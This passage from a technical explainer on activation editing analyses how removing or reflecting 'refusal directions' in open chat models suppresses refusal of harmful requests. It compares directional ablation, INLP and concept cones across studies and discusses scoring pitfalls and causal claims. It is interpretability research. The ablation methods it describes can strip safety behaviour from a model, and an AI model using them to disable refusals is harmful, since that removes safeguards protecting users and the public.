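- Selectivity is high but completeness is low. The edit may have been too weak, or it may have moved activations to a place where a frozen probe is unreliable.
- Answers about unrelated concepts change. The directions carry more than the target concept, or the strength is too high.

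## What removal and reflection do to refusal

Refusal is harder to score than grammatical number, where the experimenter only has to check whether BERT gives "is" more probability than "are". A chat model (a language model trained to follow instructions and to decline some of them) writes a whole answer, and the experimenter has to decide whether that answer is a refusal. The interventions are the ones already described, but the results depend much more on how the experimenter scores the answers.

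### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the activations' component along this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too.

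Arditi and colleagues described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in the sense that the networks refused less often once its component was removed, and sufficient in the sense that adding enough of it causes a refusal. Neither result rules out other directions with the same two properties, and later researchers found some.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) adds a restoration test, similar in purpose to the one in amnesic probing. On 64 harmful prompts, the unedited model refused 93.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% after projection along the refusal direction. The researchers then disrupted only the 3,000 internal connections, out of roughly 261,000, that most influenced the component along that direction, and refusal fell to 20.3%. Disrupting three matched random sets of connections hardly changed the model's leaning towards refusal.

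With the disruption still in place, the researchers restored each prompt token's original component along the refusal direction, a single number per token, and recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal score. This is stronger evidence than a removal effect alone, because restoring a single coordinate would not undo general damage to the model. However, the score was the log-odds of refusing at the end of the prompt, not the share of written answers that were refusals. The researchers do not conclude that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

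### Removal and reflection in five models

In June 2026, Rocchetti and Ferrara compared these one-direction edits with INLP, which can edit many directions at once. They tested five chat models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Two of their four interventions used the difference-in-means direction. Directional ablation removes this direction, and activation addition adds a multiple of it. The other two interventions removed (α = 1) or reflected (α = 2) INLP's whole subspace.

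The table shows how much each edit changed the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. A value of 0.50 means the model refused 50 fewer of every 100 harmful prompts than before the edit.

| Model | Directional ablation | Full INLP removal | Full INLP reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Yi | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
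| Llama-3 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

INLP removal reduced refusal less than directional ablation did in every model, although the gap in Yi is only five prompts. Reflection came within one prompt of directional ablation in Gemma, Yi and Llama-3. In Llama-2 it did better by 24 prompts, which is too large a gap to be explained by the choice of 100 prompts. Reflection failed in Qwen, which refused slightly more often than before.

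The starting refusal rate limits how large a change can be. Llama-3 must have refused at least 96 of the 100 prompts originally, because reflection lowered its count by 96. Qwen must have refused at most 87, because reflection raised its count by 13, so no edit could have scored above 0.87 on that model. A difference in scores between models therefore does not always mean that the edit was stronger in one of them.

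Removing one direction with directional ablation did more than removing a whole subspace with INLP. This is possible because directional ablation removes the difference in means in one step, while INLP can leave much of it behind.

### Why fewer directions can do more

Rocchetti and Ferrara also restricted INLP to the leading directions of its subspace, which preserved most of the suppression of refusal and kept perplexity close to that of the unedited model. In Qwen, reflecting the full subspace had lowered non-refusal by 0.13, but reflecting fewer directions raised it by 0.62, close to the 0.67 increase from directional ablation.

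Reflecting extra directions can cancel the effect of reflecting the leading ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose the later layers add up evidence and the model refuses when the total is positive. For a harmful request, the leading directions contribute 0.8, the later INLP directions contribute −0.5 and everything else contributes 0.7, for a total of 1. Reflecting only the leading directions gives −0.8 − 0.5 + 0.7 = −0.6, so the model complies. Reflecting all of the INLP directions gives −0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.4, so the model refuses. Removing the full INLP subspace leaves 0.7, so the model also refuses.

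The later directions can have the wrong sign because INLP selects them for how well they predict the label, regardless of how the model's layers use them. General damage is another possible explanation, since each extra direction moves the reflected activation further from its starting point and the later directions may carry information about grammar or topic. Both effects may have occurred in Qwen.

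Reflection is more prone to this problem than removal because it reverses irrelevant components instead of setting them to zero. If a later direction carries information about the length of the request, for example, removal makes that information unavailable, while reflection replaces it with a wrong value. Perplexity on ordinary text can detect some of this harm, but it is an average over many words and can miss failures that occur only on a particular kind of prompt.

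The experimenter also chooses how many directions to use. Trying many values and reporting the best one exaggerates the effect, so the experimenter should choose the number using different prompts from those used for the final score.

### Is the absence of a concept different from its opposite?

Rocchetti and Ferrara plotted the edited activations, which lay between the harmful and harmless clusters after removal and in the opposite cluster after reflection. They suggest that a model encodes the absence of a concept differently from its opposite, and call for further work.

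The plotted positions alone are weak evidence for this idea. If harmful requests average 4 along a direction and harmless ones average −3, removal moves both averages to 0, and reflection moves them to −4 and 3. Any two clusters on opposite sides of the origin would produce the same picture, including clusters the model doesn't use. The plot does show that the origin lies between the clusters in this view.

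In Llama-2, removal changed almost nothing, while reflection stopped the model from refusing 70 more prompts. This would be expected if the model requires a positive sign of harmlessness, because removal takes away the sign of harm without adding a sign of harmlessness. Two simpler explanations also fit this result.

One reason removal and reflection can affect refusal differently is that zero may lie on the refusing side of the model's threshold. Suppose harmful requests average 3, harmless ones average −3, and the later layers refuse whenever the component is above −1. Removal moves a harmful request from 3 to 0, and the model still refuses. Reflection moves it to −3, and the model complies. This difference arises from a single scale with a single threshold, without the model distinguishing the absence of harmfulness from its opposite. The affine edit of Marshall and colleagues would avoid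 the problem by measuring the component from a class average instead of from zero.

The other explanation is that the subspace contains only part of the signal. Suppose the evidence for refusal is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, the threshold is 0, and a share f of the evidence lies in the subspace. Removal multiplies the evidence by 1 − f, and reflection multiplies it by 1 − 2f. If f is 0.7, removal lowers the evidence for a harmful request from 1 to 0.3, which is above the threshold, so the model still refuses. Reflection lowers it to −0.4 and reverses the answer, because the reflected part outweighs the part that the edit missed. The missed part could be in other directions, at other token positions or in later layers that rebuild the concept.

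Only a test that includes harmless requests can distinguish these explanations. If the reference point is the cause and removal is complete, harmless requests also end up at 0, above the threshold of −1, and the model should refuse them. If removal is incomplete, a harmless request moves from −1 to −0.3, and the model should still answer it.

The results for directional ablation also count against a general difference between the absence of a concept and its opposite. Ablation is a form of removal, yet it lowered refusal as much as reflection did in Gemma, Yi and Llama-3. If these models kept refusing when the concept was absent, removing it along the difference in means should have failed too. The weakness of INLP removal in Llama-3, 0.34 against 0.95 for ablation, must therefore be due at least partly to INLP's directions.

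Better evidence for the idea would require a removal that leaves no readable trace of the concept and a reference point midway between the classes. The experimenter could then raise the strength gradually from removal to reflection. A smooth change in the refusal rate would fit a single scale. A separate kind of behaviour at α = 1, such as a request for clarification that appears at neither end, would be harder to explain with a single scale. An ordinary change of answer would not be enough, because a model can lose a concept and fall back on a default. For example, a model that loses its language signal may fall back on English.

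### The less favourable result from March

In a project three months earlier, Rocchetti had reached a different conclusion about the same five models. INLP removal generally lowered refusal, though it did not always outperform directional ablation. Reflection worked in some models but not consistently. It sharply raised perplexity in Gemma and Qwen, and caused Gemma to produce repeated text. Rocchetti had expected reflection to be stronger than removal, reasoning that it would produce harmlessness rather than only take away harmfulness, but wrote that the results did not confirm this.

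Reflection also did poorly on harmless prompts, which a complete reversal should make the model refuse. If an edit lowers refusal of harmful requests but doesn't make the model refuse harmless ones, it has not exchanged the two classes. It may have removed the concept, damaged the model or pushed all activations to the same side.

Several choices could explain the less favourable result. The March write-up concentrated on the full INLP subspace and listed a restriction to fewer directions as a next step. The June result for Qwen shows that this restriction can turn a failed reflection into a successful one. Rocchetti also warned that INLP is sensitive to the number of classifiers and the penalty on their weights, and that the settings used may not have been the best for the method.

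How the edits combine may also matter. The March project ranked candidate edits by their effects at one layer at a time, but applied some of them at several layers. That ranking is a poor guide for reflection, because two reflections can cancel. A low score for a reflection applied at several layers may therefore be due more to this cancellation than to how the model represents refusal.

Rocchetti concluded in March that the single-direction account was "surprisingly robust". The best support is that INLP's first direction closely matched the difference in means, and that adding either had similar effects in most models. The remaining directions performed poorly, but this is weaker support because it may reflect INLP's inefficiency rather than how many dimensions refusal has.

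### Counting refusals

All these comparisons rely on a score for refusal. A common method is keyword matching, which searches an answer for stock phrases of apology or inability and counts it as a non-refusal if it finds none. Keyword matching is fast and repeatable, but it gives repeated words, an evasive reply and a full answer the same score if none of them contains a stock phrase.

In the June study, keyword matching and a language model acting as judge disagreed on about 7% of the answers to harmful prompts before any edit and about 42% under reflection. Subtracting one condition's score from the other would largely cancel a scoring error that was the same in both. Because the disagreement grew so much, some of the measured change in refusal may come from scoring error.

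Disagreement between keyword matching and the judge could greatly change the count of non-refusals. Suppose keyword matching finds 95 non-refusals among 100 edited answers, and the judge disagrees about 42 of the 100. If the judge rejects 42 of the 95, only 53 remain. If some of the disagreements go the other way, the total changes less. The judge can also be wrong, particularly about garbled text, which may not be clearly a refusal or a non-refusal. Still, reflection's advantage in Llama-2 was 24 prompts, less than the overall rate of disagreement, so its lead over directional ablation is uncertain.

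Keyword matching can work well when answers stay coherent. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) scored refusals with a list of 15 phrases, and the scores agreed completely with a model judge in a check on Llama 3.1 8B. Its edits were projections, which do not reverse any components. The June figure may therefore be due more to reflection's effect on the text than to a general weakness of keyword matching.

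Rocchetti's March project added a second score, using a classifier to judge whether the content of each answer to a harmful prompt was unsafe. After INLP removal, Yi and Qwen gave fewer unsafe answers than one would expect from the non-refusal scores alone. Gemma's answers after reflection also looked safe, but only because the model was repeating itself. A model can thus stop using refusal language without providing what the user requested. Reporting refusal, unsafe content and coherence separately shows which of them an edit changed.

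### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the single-direction account. They searched for directions by their effect on the model's answers, instead of using class averages, and penalised side effects on harmless requests. The new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means and did less harm to other behaviour, so the difference in means carries something besides refusal. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 with the difference in means removed and 56.7 with the optimised direction removed.

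Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for a concept cone, which is the set of all combinations of a few orthogonal basis directions with no negative coefficients. With two basis directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is an eighth of three-dimensional space. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which sampled directions affected refusal both when removed and when added. The weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew, and larger models supported cones with more dimensions. They suggest that this is because larger models' activation vectors have more dimensions, which leaves room for more orthogonal directions.

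A cone does not by itself show that the model has several mechanisms for refusing. Suppose a model refuses when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 3, with harmful requests at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Setting either coordinate of a harmful request to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the model complies. Adding 4 to either coordinate of a harmless request gives a sum of 4, so the model refuses. Every direction between the two axes has the same effects, so the whole quarter-plane is a refusal cone, even though refusal depends only on the component along the single direction (1, 1).

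The same example explains the decline in larger cones. If n coordinates contribute equally, removing one leaves 1 − 1/n of the sum, which is 50% for two coordinates and 80% for five. If the threshold stays at 75% of the original sum, as above, removing a basis direction of a five-dimensional cone no longer brings the sum below the threshold, although removing a direction nearer the cone's centre still does. Real models are not linear in this way, so the example shows only that a cone is compatible with a single decision.

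Wollschläger and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They constructed a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means and found that removing either one weakened the other later in the network. Removing a direction at one layer cannot change an activation's component along an orthogonal direction at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Orthogonal directions are therefore not necessarily independent parts of the computation.

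"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" defines two directions as representationally independent if removing one does not change the cosine between the other and the activations at any layer examined, and vice versa. It reports a search for such directions one at a time, with each required to be independent of all earlier ones. Several affected refusal far more than random directions did, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and with enough directions the effect exceeded that of removing the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers did not increase the effect in this way.

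These results are good evidence that the directions contribute separately, but whether they belong to separate mechanisms depends on what "mechanism" means. In the two-coordinate example, removing x₁ leaves x₂ unchanged, and removing both has a larger effect than removing either one. Both would count as separate contributors, even though they are added into the same sum. The results fit a model that combines several kinds of evidence into one decision at least as well as they fit a model with several ways of deciding.

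To test whether the model uses these directions when nobody edits it, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised additions to harmful prompts to lower the activations' alignment with one of the independent directions. The alignment fell, and 36% of the prompts no longer led to a refusal, about the same as after removing the direction. So input text can change the activations' alignment with the direction. However, the optimisation also directly rewarded compliant answers, so the change in alignment may not have caused the change in behaviour. All the directions were also trained towards the same target answers, which may have made them more alike than the model's own mechanisms are.

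### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They may lack an ability or information, or the question may assume that they have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost orthogonal. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one group, and those about missing abilities or information formed another.

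Each average came from only 32 prompts per class, and random error in the averages makes two directions look less alike than they are. But many of the categories shared a set of harmless prompts, which makes their directions look more alike. Where they had enough data, Joad and colleagues checked how stable a direction was across separate samples. Random error also does not easily explain the grouping by type of refusal.

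Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more. Before the edit, each model refused half of the prompts it should have refused and half of those it should have answered, in a test set of 200. After the edit, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should have refused and 93% to 100% of those it should have answered, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, which sets how often the model refuses but does not help it tell which requests to refuse.

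These figures are close to the maximum, so two directions can look equally effective even if one is much stronger. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and found the same trade-off, although directions from non-safety categories reached the maximum somewhat more slowly. In the other models, the direction for incomplete requests differed from the rest, raising refusal of prompts that should be refused to only 65% in Llama 3 8B and leaving it at 50% in Qwen 7B. The eleven directions are therefore not fully interchangeable.

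The directions changed the wording more than anything else. Directions from questions that treat the model as human led to answers about not being a person. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and directions from harmful requests led to answers about safety or the law.

Removal gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues took prompts that each model had refused and counted how many it no longer refused after the edit.

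| Model | Range over eleven single-category directions | One direction from a mixture of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

The low figures for single categories fit poorly with another result in the same study, where removing a safety direction eliminated almost all safety refusals and left only about 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. In this table, the main safety direction eliminated just 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the large gap between single-category and mixed directions.

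A shared component could produce both patterns. Suppose each category's refusal direction is s + t, where s is common to all categories, t is specific to that category, and all these vectors are orthogonal and of length 1. The directions for any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, within the typical range. Adding any category's direction to any activation increases the component along s by the same amount, so all eleven directions should increase refusal.

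Projection behaves differently because it removes only the component along the whole direction. Projecting s + t_A out of a refusal from category B, s + t_B, removes half of s. Averaging over many categories makes the specific parts small relative to the shared part s, so projecting out the resulting direction removes more of s. On this account, the mixed direction's high scores are evidence that different refusals have something in common, even though the directions for separate categories are far from parallel.

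Joad and colleagues found direct signs of such a structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a short list of features. Some features were active during many kinds of refusal, while more were specific to a subject or style. Adding a small set of these features had effects similar to adding the original directions, while adding random features had much weaker effects. They analyzed activations just before the model began its answer, so the results can't show whether the different reasons for refusing were more separate at an earlier stage.

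### Recovering the direction from safety training

Nakamura compared three models with their versions from before safety training to find out how that training had changed them. The obvious method, subtracting the two versions' activations on the same prompts, would normally mix the effects of training with those of formatting. This is because researchers usually give the trained version prompts with special markers for the turns of a conversation, and give the earlier version plain text.

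When both versions used the same format, the change in activations occupied fewer directions, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 on one measure. The refusal direction still did not stand out, because training had also changed the models' activations on harmless questions. Nakamura therefore subtracted the average change on harmless questions from the change on harmful requests. The main direction of what remained resembled the difference in means of Arditi and colleagues, though much more closely in some models than in others. Nakamura also projected out the three leading directions of the change in activations and compared the result with a random control of the same rank.

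| Model | Cosine with the refusal direction | Refusals before | Three leading directions removed | Three random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.50 | 96% | 54% | 95% |

The cosines are averages over layers, and the best layer in Qwen reached 0.80. The random controls show that rank alone did not cause the loss of refusal in Gemma and Qwen. The effect was smaller in Llama, even though Llama's cosine was higher than Qwen's.

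That mismatch probably arose because the removal tests used the change in activations before Nakamura subtracted the part shared with harmless questions. The leading direction of that unsubtracted change had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction. The tests therefore show that refusal depends on something in these subspaces, but they do not test the direction recovered by the better comparison, with the shared part subtracted.

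These results also don't directly show how many dimensions refusal has. Removing one direction was enough to abolish refusal in Gemma, while Qwen required removing ten or more. Refusal in Qwen could still depend on a single direction. If that direction combines many of the leading directions of the training change, an experimenter would have to remove many of them to abolish refusal.

In Llama, removing the direction that accounted for the second-largest share of the change left refusal at 99%, so a direction's share of the change was a poor guide to its causal importance. Refusal was at 80% after Nakamura removed three directions but rose back to 92% after five. It fell again when the edit covered more of the network. As with reflection in Qwen, enlarging the subspace can undo part of an edit's effect, so testing only one number of directions can give a wrong estimate of how much refusal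 depends on any of them.

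## Which causal claims the results support

Suppose a researcher projects out a direction and the model then refuses less often. The researcher could claim any of four things, and each needs evidence beyond the one before:

1. This edit changed the model's behaviour. That takes a comparison of outputs before and after the edit, with a score that stays accurate on edited text.
2. This subspace affects behaviour. The experimenter also has to show that similar edits to other subspaces do not have the same effect.
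3. The model normally uses this subspace. Ordinary inputs must move activations along the subspace, and those movements must change the output through the same later computations as the edit.
4. The subspace represents the named concept. It must follow the concept, even in cases where the concept and its usual companions come apart.

A model can use a subspace that researchers have mislabeled. Most English plural nouns end in "s", so a direction that separates singular from plural subjects could represent spelling instead of number. Testing the direction on "children" and "bus" would distinguish these possibilities. If it represents number, "children" should fall on the plural side and "bus" on the singular side.

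### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and setting it to a chosen value tests whether it is sufficient. Both words have narrower meanings here than in logic. A component is necessary if the behaviour becomes rarer when the experimenter removes the component at one place and leaves the rest of the activation alone. It is sufficient if changing it produces the behaviour, given everything else the model has computed from the prompt.

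A component can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a model holds two copies of the subject's number and predicts "are" if either copy is plural. For a plural subject, removing one copy changes nothing, so neither copy is necessary. For a singular subject, setting one copy to plural produces "are", so either copy is sufficient. If the model instead predicts "are" only when both copies are plural, each copy is necessary and neither is sufficient. An experimenter who only removed copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the first model ignores both.

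Guerner and colleagues draw a similar distinction for information with their erasure and encapsulation scores. A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed for refusal directions.

### Features that accompany the concept

Probes tend to pick up features that merely accompany a concept, which can make the results of a removal test badly misleading. Kumar and colleagues measured this effect by building classifiers that gained nothing from using the concept. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" and "never", so the concept to remove was negation. They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value for negation, which made negation useless for the task.

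They then ran INLP to remove negation and kept the classifier fixed. Removal should have had little effect, but accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. In similar tests on two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, each of these drops would count as evidence that the classifier used the concept.

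Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. When accuracy started to drop, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. The projection had mixed length into the features that the classifier used.

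A random control of equal rank can reveal damage from removing many directions, but not whether the probe has picked up features the task itself uses. A difference in means between classes can also include such features. If most of the women in a dataset are nurses and most of the men are surgeons, the difference in means for gender includes part of the difference between the professions.

The best remedy is to balance the data to remove the correlation. The contradiction classifier did not fall to chance when there was no correlation. Another useful check, based on the classifiers of Kumar and colleagues, is to run the same removal on a model trained to ignore the concept. This is practical for a small classifier, but it would be hard to retrain a large language model on text in which grammatical number never varies.

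### Activations the model never produces

An edit combines the nullspace part of an activation with a concept part that may never occur with it in ordinary text. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

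In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points for nearly every shape that natural activations could form. They also examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, including one based on differences in means. In all three, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

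Grant and colleagues stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods. The difference is harmless to claims about the output if the next layer's weights ignore it, or if later layers use only the sign of a component and the edit leaves that sign alone. It is harmful if it wakes up a part of the network that natural activations leave inactive. Their example is a small network with three units:

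u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference in means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
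| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference makes the network answer A for both B activations. But for the first one, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. Someone who checked only the answers would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

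Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the network answers "B". They conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural activation. However, this point is also the average of the two A activations. A class average can therefore be unnatural too, and an edit that moves activations to it can fail for that reason.

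An edit can also have effects that appear only in contexts the test leaves out. In an extended version of the example, with u₃ active after the edit, the network switches to a third answer when a value from the context exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, no value below 1 would cause the switch. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low values would miss this effect, so it helps to test the same edit in varied contexts.

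When researchers train an edit rather than compute it, they can add a penalty that pulls edited activations towards natural ones with the intended concept values. In an artificial ten-class task, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The edits succeeded in over 99% of cases either way. Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

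The strength of the edit matters most in a projection experiment, because a high strength may put a concept component far outside its normal range. Replacing the component with one from a real sentence of the opposite class keeps it within that range, which gives better evidence of what the model normally does.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

A direction can seem to carry a concept because it combines two unrelated directions, one that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero,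 and the third carries x to the output.

In this network, removing v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 by nullspace projection changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes zero for every input. Reflection changes it to (0, −x, x), and the output becomes −x. These are the results one would expect if v carried the input, even though v does not involve the third unit. Both edits produce them by transferring variation from the disconnected first unit to the inactive second unit.

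Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands milk to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP's hidden units for a direction that would make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name when the value along it was copied from a sentence with the names in the other order. They repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8.

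The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they replaced | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, replacing one direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation had almost none. Removing the part of the direction that lies in the nullspace of the MLP's output weights also eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the nullspace part.

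Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that this should not be called an illusion. The MLP directions changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so one component that shifts the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

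Wu and colleagues also object to the nullspace test because it seems to reject the third unit in the copying network. When x is 1 and the replacement value comes from an input of 5, replacing the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. If the replacement leaves out the nullspace part of the unit's direction, the output rises only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

This calculation does not rescale the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction v also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than the third unit does. The test therefore cannot distinguish v from the third unit in this network, because the network has a single output and so only one direction lies outside the nullspace. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so it does not have this problem.

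Makelov and colleagues note that their finding can also be described as two subspaces in the MLP that carry the names' positions and normally cancel each other out. On either description, the results support the claim that the direction can affect GPT-2's answer, but they count against the claim that the model normally uses it, because the layer as a whole does not normally pass on this information.

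The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because of its effect on the output. A difference in means has no component along a direction where both classes have the same average, so it can't include a pathway that is equally inactive in both. Makelov and colleagues also think the problem is less likely with edits to the residual stream, which is where most projection experiments are done.

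### Labels that name the wrong concept

Researchers usually look for a refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two concepts by adding harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

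*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, grouped by whether the model refused. In a forum post about the paper, the researchers raise the possibility that these later activations might still represent harmfulness, and that the model misjudged the unusual requests.

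Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to separate the concepts causally. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions. They then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, instructing the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

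The change to "Certainly" is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, because a general push towards refusal would not produce an agreeable word. The "No" result is weaker evidence because "No" resembles a refusal. The refusal direction could make that word more likely even if it also made the model represent the request as more harmful. Neutral answers, such as the letters A and B, would avoid this problem.

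The right label may also differ from model to model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 42 matched pairs of requests to test whether refusal in OLMo-3 depends on moral content in general. It swapped increasingly large parts of a moral subspace between the two requests in each pair. The model's moral judgments changed more as the swapped part grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. "Moral content" would therefore be too broad a label for what affects refusal in OLMo-3, although refusal in Llama 3.1 8B did respond to broader moral content.

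Training can change how separable two concepts are. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples a model's harmfulness and refusal directions. In such a model, it may be harder to find cases that show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

### Concepts without an absent state

Some concepts can't be absent. A job applicant always has an age, and an English noun used as a subject is normally either singular or plural. Removing such a concept can test whether the model depends on the information, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the concept were absent, because no real input corresponds to the edited activation.

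Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, took this into account when they compared methods for estimating how a concept affects a model's prediction. They had GPT-4o write texts from specified facts, then changed one fact and had it write the text again. The difference between a model's predictions for the two versions was the reference effect. The texts were interviews with nurses, personal statements by job applicants and descriptions of symptoms. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to the symptoms, because a patient can lack a symptom.

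Even there, LEACE did poorly. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best method, which looked for a similar text with the desired symptom value. LEACE ranked pairs of effects in the right order only 46% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 75% for the best method. (The LEACE figures cover only models with public weights, so the comparison isn't exact.)

One reason may be that erasing a concept is different from representing its absence. Standard LEACE moves the average activations for "headache" and "no headache" to the overall mean, which is between them. To represent a patient without a headache, an edit should move activations to the "no headache" average, as affine concept editing does. The reference effects also include the effects of any other facts that change when the first fact changes, whereas LEACE is designed to remove one concept.

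Setting a concept to a real value avoids the need for a state in which the concept is absent. Guerner and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect. Replacing the concept component with one for the desired value gave better estimates of the effect than removing it with either INLP or LEACE.

### What a null result can show

An edit may have no effect because the model doesn't use the concept. Alternatively, the model may encode the concept nonlinearly, keep a copy at another position, or use it at a different layer. BERT's redundant cues for number show how easily an experimenter can edit the wrong place. Makelov and colleagues add that backup components may become active only when an edit disrupts the usual ones.

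A null result is more informative if the experimenter states the smallest effect that the test could have detected. For example, an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 sentences has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the model could still depend slightly on the subspace even if accuracy is the same after the edit.

The test also needs a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to exist. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to measure how much of the refusal direction lies in OLMo-3's moral subspace, and ran the same measurement on directions already known to carry moral content. At the token just before the answer, 40% to 47% of their length lay in the subspace, while random directions with matching variation could reach about 56%. The measurement could not distinguish moral directions from random ones at that position, so a low figure for refusal there would have been uninformative.

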